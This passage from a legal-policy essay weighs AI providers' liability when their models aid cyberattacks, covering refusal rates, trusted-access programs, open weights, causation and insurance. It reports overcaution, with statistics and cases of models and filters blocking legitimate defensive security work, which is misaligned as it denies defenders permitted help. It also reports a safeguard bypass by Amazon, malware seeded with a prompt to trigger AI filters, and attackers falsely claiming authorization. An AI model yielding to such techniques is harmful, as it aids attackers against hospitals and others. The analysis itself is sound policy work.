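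### Child-abuse material, copyright and sex trafficking

American law on child sexual abuse material is close to a pure actual-knowledge rule. An online service that learns of such material must report it to a national clearinghouse and faces large fines if it knowingly and willfully fails to do so, but the statute expressly doesn't require services to search for it. In 2023 the clearinghouse received about 36 million reports, including more than 30 million from Meta's services, about 1.5 million from Google and 267 from Apple.

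Meta searched far more widely than Apple, which encrypts many of its users' messages and doesn't run a large social network, so the gap doesn't mean that Meta had 100,000 times as much abuse on its services. But companies under the same legal duty made very different decisions about how hard to look, and the law allowed all of them. The millions of reports from companies that had no duty to search also show that a knowledge rule doesn't make every company look away. However, public disgust at this crime gives companies a powerful reason to look, probably more powerful than any a provider would have over a stolen customer database.

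The quality of reports has been a problem here too. In 2024, Shelby Grossman and colleagues at Stanford reported in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that police struggled to decide which reports were urgent, partly because many lacked basic information. Hacking would be harder to report well. Software can recognize a known abuse image by comparing it with a database, and possessing the image is almost always a crime, but a request to scan a hospital's network may be legal.

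Copyright shows what can happen when a company loses protection by ignoring a complaint. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from more than 108 million. In about 4% of them, the targeted material didn't match the copyrighted work at all. About 28% raised other questions about their validity. Most of the requests were automated and went to Google's search engine, so the figures may not describe smaller services. They also don't measure how often companies removed material by mistake.

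The comparison works fairly well for warnings from outside the provider. If a provider became liable whenever it ignored an accusation against a customer, a security firm's competitor could accuse it of hacking, and the provider might close the firm's account to be safe. The comparison is weaker for the provider's own alerts, which come from its staff and software rather than from someone with a grudge against the customer.

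The exception to Section 230 that Congress made for sex trafficking in 2018 offers some evidence of how companies react when they lose immunity. Within days of the vote, Craigslist closed its personal ads section rather than try to screen the ads more carefully, saying it couldn't take the risk without jeopardizing its other services. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that prosecutors had charged anyone with the new federal crime in only one known case. It also reported that parts of the market had moved to websites abroad, where American investigators had more trouble getting evidence.

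It's hard to say how much of this the exception caused, because the authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for such ads, just before the exception became law. Craigslist could also drop personal ads without losing much revenue. An AI provider would lose much of its business if it stopped its model from writing software, so it would have a stronger reason than Craigslist had to pay for monitoring.

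Courts then disagreed about how much a company must know before a trafficking victim can sue it. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that the exception covers only a website whose own conduct breaks the criminal law, and that turning a blind eye to users' posts isn't enough. In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), the Seventh Circuit let a victim sue a software company that had sold Backpage tailored products and advice, because it allegedly should have known what its customer was doing. Salesforce worked closely with one notorious customer, whereas a provider that hasn't reviewed a flag on one account in a million can more plausibly say that it didn't know. It therefore matters a great deal whether the law also requires providers to check for misuse.

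## Whether liability would take useful tools away from defenders

When Congress exposed websites to more liability over sex trafficking, Craigslist closed its personal ads. An AI provider worried about hacking lawsuits could respond similarly, though less drastically, by having its model refuse most security questions. That would stop some attackers, but it would also hinder the people who defend hospitals against them.

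### What defenders use the models for

A hospital's security team can use a model to search the hospital's software for flaws and write fixes. It can also use the model to attack the hospital's network, with permission, to learn whether a criminal could get in. After a real break-in, the team can use the model to work out what a malicious program does and trace the intruder's movements through thousands of log entries.

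Much defensive work requires the same help an attacker would want. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, points out that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it, because attackers may be unable to reach the flaw or it may matter only in a rare configuration. Defenders also need a working attack to check that a repair stops it.

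By 2025, AI had begun to find and repair software flaws cheaply. That August, the American defense research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for automated systems. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws.

The largest published results come from Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly without stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found using an older Anthropic model on an earlier version. One bank used Mythos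 Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 flaws in them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these by late May. Of those, about 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many reports were recent, but some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code did better, using a publicly available Anthropic model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

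In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic wanted people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months and found that its lists didn't match each other or add up to the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed, though VulnCheck still considers such tools incredibly valuable. The Firefox results are easier to trust because Mozilla had to repair the flaws itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, also found 81 new Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, according to OpenAI's figures in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

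### How often models block honest security work

The best measurements of refusals come from a competition in which student teams defended live systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests the teams made, all of them legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models most often refused requests to help secure a system's settings (43.8%) and analyze malware (34.3%). They never refused to help with logs.

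Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%. Students who said they were authorized were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. When the researchers removed the authorization claims from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. Half the requests that combined an authorization claim with attack vocabulary were refused, but the published percentages imply there were only about ten such requests.

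These figures somewhat overstate outright refusals because they also include vague advice. It is reasonable for the models to treat claims of authorization as suspect, since the extortionist of August 2025 and the espionage group both claimed to be authorized testers. But honest defenders then need a way to prove who they are outside the conversation.

Newer models were much more willing to help with attacks. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models on 20 offensive challenges, and six refused at most 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. Most of the recent complaints are instead about the separate filters that providers put around their models.

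When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said it rejected anything even indirectly related to security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that asking for secure code was enough to make Fable switch the conversation to a weaker model. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026) reports both complaints. In November, in *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, 2026), a product engineer described asking Claude Code to improve the security of the engineer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. People whose work goes smoothly have less reason to write about it, so these accounts don't show how common the problem is.

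The most serious example comes from the attack on Hugging Face. The company used AI agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But hosted models had first blocked the analysis because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. It said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but advised other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack.

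Attackers have begun to use AI safety filters against defenders. Russian hackers hid a fake request about nuclear weapons in a malicious script to try to trigger the filters during analysis, according to *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026).

Better filters would help defenders keep useful tools. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of its topic or the user's stated purpose. A provider would weigh how much the answer contributes to an attack, how risky and complex that attack is, how much defenders gain, and how often honest users make such requests. It might then let a model explain how malware survives a restart, which defenders often need to know, but not write new malware.

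### What happened when the government objected to Fable 5

Government pressure, as well as lawsuits, can give a provider reason to be strict. In June 2026 Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model write "proofs of concept", small programs that demonstrate a flaw. The Trump administration soon restricted access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said the prompts supported defensive work. She thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Others feared AI companies would remove abilities defenders already relied on.

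Anthropic restored access about two weeks later with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If Moussouris is right about the prompts, the filter probably also blocks some legitimate work.

The episode shows how a provider may behave under pressure, but a provider could resist more easily in a lawsuit, because negligence law at least lets it argue that a stricter filter would do more harm than good.

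### When a provider would block too much

Suppose a stricter filter would stop one more $10 million attack a year but also block work worth $30 million to defenders and the people they protect. The filter would leave society $20 million worse off. The provider itself would lose only $5 million from blocking that work, through canceled subscriptions, because most of the benefit of security work goes to others.

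The table gives the yearly cost in millions of dollars.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 10 | 30 |
| Provider, liable only for intent | 0 | 5 |
| Provider, negligence law applied correctly | 0 | 5 |
| Provider, negligence law with a 60% risk of a wrong verdict | 6 | 5 |
| Provider, strict liability | 10 | 5 |

Under strict liability, the provider adopts the filter because doing so saves $10 million in damages and loses only $5 million in sales. Under negligence law, a court that weighed the costs correctly would not require a $30 million precaution to prevent a $10 million loss, so the provider could leave the filter out without being held liable. But if there is a 60% chance that a court will wrongly hold the provider liable, leaving the filter out has an expected cost of $6 million. That is more than the $5 million in lost sales, so the provider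 adopts the filter anyway.

The provider would keep the filter off if the risk of a wrong verdict were below 50%. Legal fees lower that threshold. If defending the lawsuit cost $2 million, win or lose, the provider would adopt the filter at any risk above 30%.

Courts might well give too little weight to the legitimate security work that a stricter filter would block. A jury would see the losses of the hospital suing the provider, but the defenders whom the filter would have blocked would not be in the courtroom. They could rarely sue the provider themselves, since it generally has no duty to answer security questions. Judges could reduce the problem by requiring a hospital that proposes a stricter filter to present evidence of how much legitimate work the filter would block.

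An intent rule avoids this mistake but can lead providers to leave out worthwhile filters. If the same filter cost defenders only $6 million, of which the provider bore $1 million, society would gain $4 million from it. A provider liable only for intent would still save $1 million by leaving it out.

### Trusted access

A provider can avoid much of this conflict if it can tell who the defenders are. Under trusted access, it verifies security professionals and gives them abilities it withholds from the public. OpenAI began its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and offered $10 million in credits for defensive work (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The program is now called Daybreak and has two levels, while Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three since October.

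| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs | Organizations and adults |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Authorized attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organizations |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on systems, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 people |
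| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 people, after a review involving the US government |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Individuals who apply to OpenAI need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which makes a stolen password harder to use. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop letting Defense Access users rely on long-lived API keys. That should help against the trade in stolen keys, unless the thief has also taken over the customer's computers.

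Anthropic asks for more evidence before granting Red Team Access. A testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services, and supply a recent redacted report, contract or client reference.

These conditions leave out many honest people. OpenAI doesn't accept individuals under 18, and a student or independent researcher applying alone can't normally get access to either company's offensive levels. Two experienced testers who started a firm six months ago would need outside recognition to qualify for Anthropic's offensive levels. Hospitals that buy security products instead of employing specialists may also miss out. Anthropic accepts some defensive products, but not yet those that let customers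 prompt the model.

People outside the United States face further obstacles. Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. US controls imposed in June at first barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fortune. Anthropic had just extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, in fields such as healthcare, power and water, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

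The engineer who writes as techtipsy also objected to handing over a passport, waiting several business days and giving up exemptions from data retention. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, which is still too long for a hospital that applies during an attack. Red Team Access has a target of two weeks, and reviews are running late. Security professionals told InternetUA that even after verification, the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

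Despite these gaps, trusted access can make a strict public filter worthwhile. If verification restored $25 million of the $30 million that defenders lost in the example, the filter would cost them $5 million and prevent a $10 million attack. A court could then reasonably call a provider careless for omitting the filter. A provider that verifies defenders may therefore have to be stricter with everyone else.

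### When a verified user turns criminal

Verifying who someone is can't establish what they will do. In December 2025, two American security professionals pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort companies with ransomware. Ryan Goldberg had managed responses to cyberattacks at one security firm, and Kevin Martin had negotiated with ransomware gangs for another. One victim, a medical device company, paid more than $1 million. Both men might well have passed an identity and employment check.

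A provider should be liable if it skipped the checks it had promised, ignored serious alerts, or left access on after learning of an arrest, but not merely because it trusted someone with a genuine record. A provider that removes some safeguards for users it trusts also has good reason to watch them more closely. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

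A provider could reasonably face a stricter rule for verified users than for ordinary accounts, because it chooses these users, has relatively few of them, and could insure against their crimes. But a provider that had to pay for every crime by a verified user would probably drop independent researchers and small firms first, because they bring in little revenue and are harder to check.

### Laws that protect security researchers

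Several governments have tried to stop computer crime laws from punishing honest security research. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort a system's owner doesn't qualify. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop owners from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

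American copyright law also restricts breaking the digital locks on software. The Librarian of Congress has exempted good-faith security research since 2015. In 2024 the Librarian renewed that exemption but rejected a separate one for testing generative AI for bias and other failings. The Copyright Office had concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' terms of service and control over accounts, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change.

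In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires each country to appoint a body that coordinates reports of security flaws, but largely leaves the criminal law on security research to national parliaments. Since 2023 Belgium has allowed people to test systems without the owner's permission if they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find. Portugal created a similar exemption in December 2025. A researcher protected by Belgian law may still be breaking another country's law if the system being tested is there.

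Researchers who test AI models can also lose their accounts for trying to get around the safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. Such a promise would protect people who find weaknesses in a provider's monitoring, but the provider would still need a way to tell them from attackers.

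These rules all protect researchers, not the providers that serve them. Extending the protection to providers would achieve little, because good-faith researchers seldom cause anyone large losses. Providers' main risk comes from users who lied about being researchers or later turned to crime, and those users would not be acting in good faith.

If legislators want providers to keep serving defenders, they need to address the risk that liability will lead providers to turn them away. For example, they could create a rebuttable presumption that a provider took reasonable care if it verified the user by a published method, monitored the account and acted on warnings. Researchers doing honest work would keep their own protection from prosecution even if a provider had not verified them.

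### Whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more

Nobody has measured the overall effect of publishing weights. *The safety penalty* (2026), by David Bianco of Cisco's Talos security group, argues that restrictions on hosted models mostly burden defenders, because attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them while most security teams depend on hosted services. Bianco advises teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback. But he goes too far in saying that attackers avoid this burden entirely. Talos's own study of hackers' chat logs found that the hackers still worked mostly with hosted models, whose filters can block them.

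Open-weight models clearly help some defenders, as Hugging Face discovered. They also let a company keep its findings secret. Crowdfense, which buys software flaws, told InternetUA that it uses its own systems to search for flaws because an unknown one can be worth millions of dollars. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said the restrictions on hosted models were pushing law-abiding researchers toward Chinese open-weight models. A liability rule that discouraged American companies from publishing weights could strengthen that trend, since GLM-5.2 would still be available from China.

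The attackers who gain most may be those with the least skill. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that the long training of a doctor or engineer also teaches professional ethics, which is one reason murderous doctors are rare. AI gives people the ability without the training. The low-skilled man in the OALABS logs fits this description. He used hosted models, but an open-weight model would have given him similar help, and no provider could have banned him.

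The balance also depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws that models find. A software company can fix its own code in days, but a hospital may have to wait for a manufacturer to update a scanner, then test the update before using the scanner on patients. If attackers get a powerful model when defenders do, they can exploit the flaw in the meantime. This is a good argument for giving defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing did, before anyone publishes the weights of a comparable model.

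The argument is weaker when attackers can already download a similar model. Releasing another may then help defenders more, as Ramakrishnan suggests, especially if the new model is cheaper to run or better at writing fixes.

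## Whether victims could prove their case and recover their losses

A right to sue makes providers more careful only if victims can use it. Suppose the hospital in Case 1 loses $10 million and wants to sue the provider for negligence. That loss is close to the average for an American data breach in 2025, which cost more than $10.2 million, compared with $4.4 million worldwide, according to Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). The hospital has to find out whose model the attacker used before it can argue about that provider's safeguards.

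### Finding the right company

The hospital's logs record what the intruder did, but a command from Claude Code looks much like one from Qwen or a person. Very fast activity suggests that an AI was involved, but not which one. Investigators can sometimes find out if the attacker leaves his tools on a server, as the man in the OALABS logs did, or if the police seize his computer. Malware that consults a model while it runs can also reveal which model it uses. In July 2025, Ukraine's cyber-emergency team found a program called LameHug that sent requests to a Qwen model through Hugging Face. A provider may also warn victims, as Anthropic did in the espionage case, but no general American law requires it to.

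Otherwise the proof is in the logs of the provider, or of a cloud host or software firm that resold the model. These companies don't keep all their logs for long. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally deleted business customers' requests after about 30 days, though Anthropic's policy has been to keep conversations for up to two years if its filters flag them. The evidence is therefore likely to last longest in Case 2, where the provider noticed something, and shortest in Case 1, where it noticed nothing. IBM found in 2025 that companies took an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. In an extortion case, the hospital learns of the attack from the extortionist, which gives it a chance to act before the logs are deleted.

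The hospital's lawyers should write to the main providers at once, because American law requires a company to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The letter could include the text of the ransom note and the internet addresses the attacker used, so that providers can search for them. A federal court wouldn't normally punish a provider that had already deleted the logs on its usual schedule. But if a provider deleted them after receiving the letter, to keep them from the hospital, the judge could tell the jury to presume that the logs were damaging to the provider's case.

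To see the logs, the hospital could sue the unknown attacker as "John Doe" and ask the court for an early subpoena to the provider. Some states, including Texas and New York, allow limited requests for evidence before a lawsuit begins. A judge would want some reason to suspect that provider, and would probably refuse to let the hospital search ten companies' records without one.

The provider might object that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, stops it from giving customers' messages to private litigants. Courts have applied that law to email services, but whether it covers chatbots is unsettled, partly because the provider's own system receives the messages. Privacy has not always prevented disclosure so far. A judge ordered OpenAI to give the alleged stalker's chat logs to his victim's lawyers, and OpenAI had to hand over 20 million anonymized conversations in the copyright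 lawsuits by *The New York Times* and others.

### Showing that the model mattered

Suppose the hospital gets the logs, and experts agree that this attacker would have succeeded 70% of the time without the model and 90% of the time with it. Of every 90 successful attacks, 70 would have succeeded anyway, so the model accounts for the other 20:

*(0.90 − 0.70) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 22%*

American courts usually require the hospital to show that the provider's carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. A 22% chance is far below half, so the hospital would recover nothing. If the attacker's chance without the model had been below 45%, it could have recovered the full $10 million. (The formula assumes that the model never ruins an attack that would otherwise have worked. Without that assumption the share could be as high as 33%, which is still too low.)

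This all-or-nothing test gives providers poor incentives. If 90 hospitals each lost $10 million in such attacks, the model would have caused $200 million of the damage and the provider would pay nothing. If the attackers' chance of success without the model were 40%, the model would have caused $500 million of the damage, but the provider would pay for all $900 million.

Under proportional liability, the provider would pay for the share of the risk it added, or about $2.2 million to each hospital in the original example. American courts allow similar claims in a few areas. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court allowed a claim for a late cancer diagnosis that had reduced a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken recover damages from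 its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell whose pills had caused which injury. But those pills were practically identical, and AI models are not. New York's highest court also refused to extend market-share liability to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta*.

A strong argument for proportional liability is that the provider pays total damages equal to the harm it caused. However, 70 hospitals that would have been hacked anyway would also be compensated, there would be many more lawsuits, and the awards would depend on percentages that experts will dispute.

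The 70% is especially open to dispute. In a negligence case, it should reflect what the attacker would have done if the provider had stopped him, and he might have switched to an open-weight model. If that gave him an 85% chance of success, the provider's share would fall to less than 6%, or about $560,000. Most providers could make this argument, because open-weight models trail hosted ones closely in AISI's tests. But the 70% also assumes that the attacker would have tried without AI. If hacking without it took so much work that he would have attacked this hospital only half the time, his overall chance of success without the model would be 35%. The model's share would then be 61%, and the hospital would recover all its losses under the ordinary test.

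A model can also worsen an attack that would have happened anyway. If an intruder used a model to copy all of a hospital's records but would have copied only a tenth of them by hand, the hospital can claim the damage from the other nine tenths.

Judges sometimes ease the requirement to prove causation. Weil thinks victims will struggle to prove that better testing would have changed what an opaque model did. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed too much of a drug. The court held that if carelessness is wrongful because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

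Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs with strong evidence of carelessness to get the most leeway. That would help the hospital more in Case 2 than in Case 1. Leeway is also more useful when the evidence is unclear than when both sides' experts agree on 22%.

### How much AI adds to an attacker's ability

No study gives the percentages a court would need. The best experiment is a randomized trial for Britain's AISI, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted hacking challenges, half with AI tools and half without. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit of AI was not statistically significant and that people with AI almost never solved the harder challenges.

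By April 2026 that had changed. Sperisen and colleagues found that the newer AI agents made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. A provider would cite the trial if the attack took place in 2025, while a hospital attacked today would cite the follow-up. But the follow-up compared agents with people, so it doesn't measure how much the agents improved a given criminal's hacking.

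It is also unclear who benefits most from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the others, and elite teams up to 4.1 times as many, while less-skilled teams did worse. The teams using AI may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which relies on estimates from human and simulated experts, found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the added risk.

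CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that AI has mainly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and evidence from real attacks mostly supports this. Beazley Security reported that attackers' methods had barely changed by the second quarter of 2026, although AI-assisted attacks were becoming more frequent and effective (Wells (2026), in *AI making security ‘noisier’ as vulnerability disclosures surge 36%*). A provider would use this to argue that the attacker could have carried out the attack without its model. The hospital's better reply is that cheap attacks reach victims whom criminals would once have ignored.

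### When the loss is only money

Even if the hospital proved causation, it might not recover damages, because most of its loss is financial. Under the economic-loss rule, American negligence law generally doesn't compensate strangers for lost money unless they also suffered injury or property damage. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the company that had chartered the boat couldn't recover for losing the use of it. The rule's main purpose is to stop one mistake from producing endless claims. In 2019, the California Supreme Court applied the rule to reject claims by businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighborhood.

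There are several ways around the rule:

- If the attack ruined servers or a scanner, the hospital could claim for the damage and the income lost as a result. Courts disagree about whether erased data counts as property.
- Some courts allow financial claims when the defendant had a special relationship with the victim, but the provider and the hospital are strangers.
- In Pennsylvania, *Dittman* allows such claims if the duty of care exists independently of any contract.
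- Some courts make an exception when the defendant could foresee exactly who would lose money.

Judges have disagreed over the last exception in hacking cases. After criminals stole card numbers from the payment company Heartland, a federal appeals court held in 2013 that the rule didn't block the card-issuing banks' negligence claim at that stage, partly because Heartland knew which banks would suffer. In 2018 another appeals court, applying different states' laws, rejected similar claims against the grocery chain Schnucks. Unlike Heartland, an AI provider can foresee only that some hospital will be attacked, not which one.

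Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a new duty to take care that their agents don't commit fraud and similar wrongs, even when the loss is purely financial. He relies partly on a New York decision that let victims of a banker's fraud sue the bank, which knew or should have known that the banker was a risk. Ramakrishnan's proposal fits an agent that cheats people on its own better than one that follows a criminal's orders, because he also thinks people should rarely have to pay for financial crimes they merely enabled.

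The federal hacking statute covers clean-up costs and income lost when service is interrupted. But it expressly rules out lawsuits over negligently designed software, so it is much more useful against the attacker than against an AI provider.

### Dividing the blame

The provider will also blame the hospital, and a jury might well agree if administrators could log in from home with only a password. In most states the hospital's own carelessness reduces what it recovers, and many of those states bar recovery entirely if it was more than half to blame. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia usually deny recovery to a plaintiff who was even slightly careless.

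Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the provider, 15% to the maker of the hospital's insecure remote-access software, and 15% to the hospital. If the attacker cannot be found, how much the victim can recover depends heavily on state law.

| Rule | What the provider owes on a $10 million loss |
|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $2 million |
| The provider also pays the attacker's share | $7 million |
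| The provider pays everything except the hospital's share | $8.5 million |

The *Restatement* favors the middle rule when the defendant was at fault for failing to protect someone from the specific crime that occurred. This seems right for a flagged account, because otherwise the careless company would pay less when the criminal's conduct was worse. Under the last rule, the provider could try to recover the software maker's 15% share from the maker, but the hospital's contract with the maker may have limited the maker's liability.

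If the attacker had reached the model through another firm's coding assistant, the jury would consider that firm's fault too. The firm might bear more blame than the provider if it had ignored warnings about the user, but very little if only the provider could see the attack.

A state that combined proportional liability with separate shares of fault would discount the award twice. The provider would owe 20% of $2.2 million, or $440,000, which might not cover the hospital's expert witness fees.

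### Who has the money

The largest providers could easily cover one hospital's losses, but a catastrophe could cost more than a developer can pay. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion disaster. The totals below, in millions of dollars, add the cost of each set of safeguards to the expected damage. The company's total assumes strict liability and counts damage only up to the $5 billion it could lose.

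| Safeguards | Cost | Risk of disaster | Total for society | Total for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society needs the comprehensive safeguards, but the company does best with the basic ones. If the advanced safeguards were enough to satisfy a jury, negligence law would give the company a reason to choose them, since they cost $50 million and would save it an expected $60 million. But negligence law wouldn't give it a reason to choose the comprehensive safeguards, because even the threat of bankruptcy wouldn't make it worthwhile to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $60 million.

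A small open-weight developer may have too little money to pay a judgment, and a foreign developer may be outside the jurisdiction of American courts. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a New Jersey worker couldn't sue an English manufacturer there over the machine that injured him, because the company hadn't directed its business at the state. A Chinese company that sells subscriptions to Americans would find that argument harder to make than one that only posts weights online. Even if the hospital won, it might not be able to collect in China, where courts have enforced few American judgments, so it would need to find the company's assets in the United States.

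A provider's terms of service can shift losses to victims or customers. A hospital harmed in an attack isn't bound by terms it never agreed to, but many hospitals use these models for paperwork, and the provider's lawyers would look for an arbitration clause or a limit on damages in the hospital's own contract. The terms may also require a software firm that resells the model to reimburse the provider. Customers are typically responsible for whatever happens under their accounts, so a small business with a stolen API key could face a demand for money it doesn't have.

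### What insurers cover

For many hospitals, their own cyber insurance will matter more than any lawsuit. In September 2026 the insurer Beazley confirmed that it covers cyberattacks whether or not the attacker used AI, after the industry had been mostly noncommittal for years (Jones, *Insurance sector begins to offer clarity on AI-related cyber claims*, 2026). Another insurer, CFC, is adding explicit AI cover to its policies for financial institutions, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026).

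Once an insurer has paid, it can usually take over the hospital's claim against the provider. Insurers might be better plaintiffs than hospitals because they can afford to litigate and see enough attacks that they can notice when the same model is used repeatedly.

The provider's own liability insurance is less certain. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarizes a study of insurers' regulatory filings, which found that most policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses. These policies may still cover such losses, but disputes are more likely. Munich Re insures AI developers against several kinds of loss, including privacy violations and harmful content. Berkley filed an exclusion for practically anything to do with AI in some specialty policies.

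Since January 2026 insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. These can remove cover for bodily injury and property damage, the harms for which a patient could most easily sue. The exclusions define generative AI to include any trained system that can create code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, so they clearly apply to coding agents. Nobody has published figures on how many insurers have adopted them, though a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said more insurers are asking regulators for permission to do so.

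Insurers have little experience to go on. In one database the RAND researchers examined, 150 of 249 generative AI lawsuits concerned intellectual property or improper training. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 assessment that generative AI fails three of the industry's nine tests of insurability and strains five more. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, because cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. That is a fair precedent for losses like the hospital's, but less so for thousands of claims in the same week from a flaw in one popular model.

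### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

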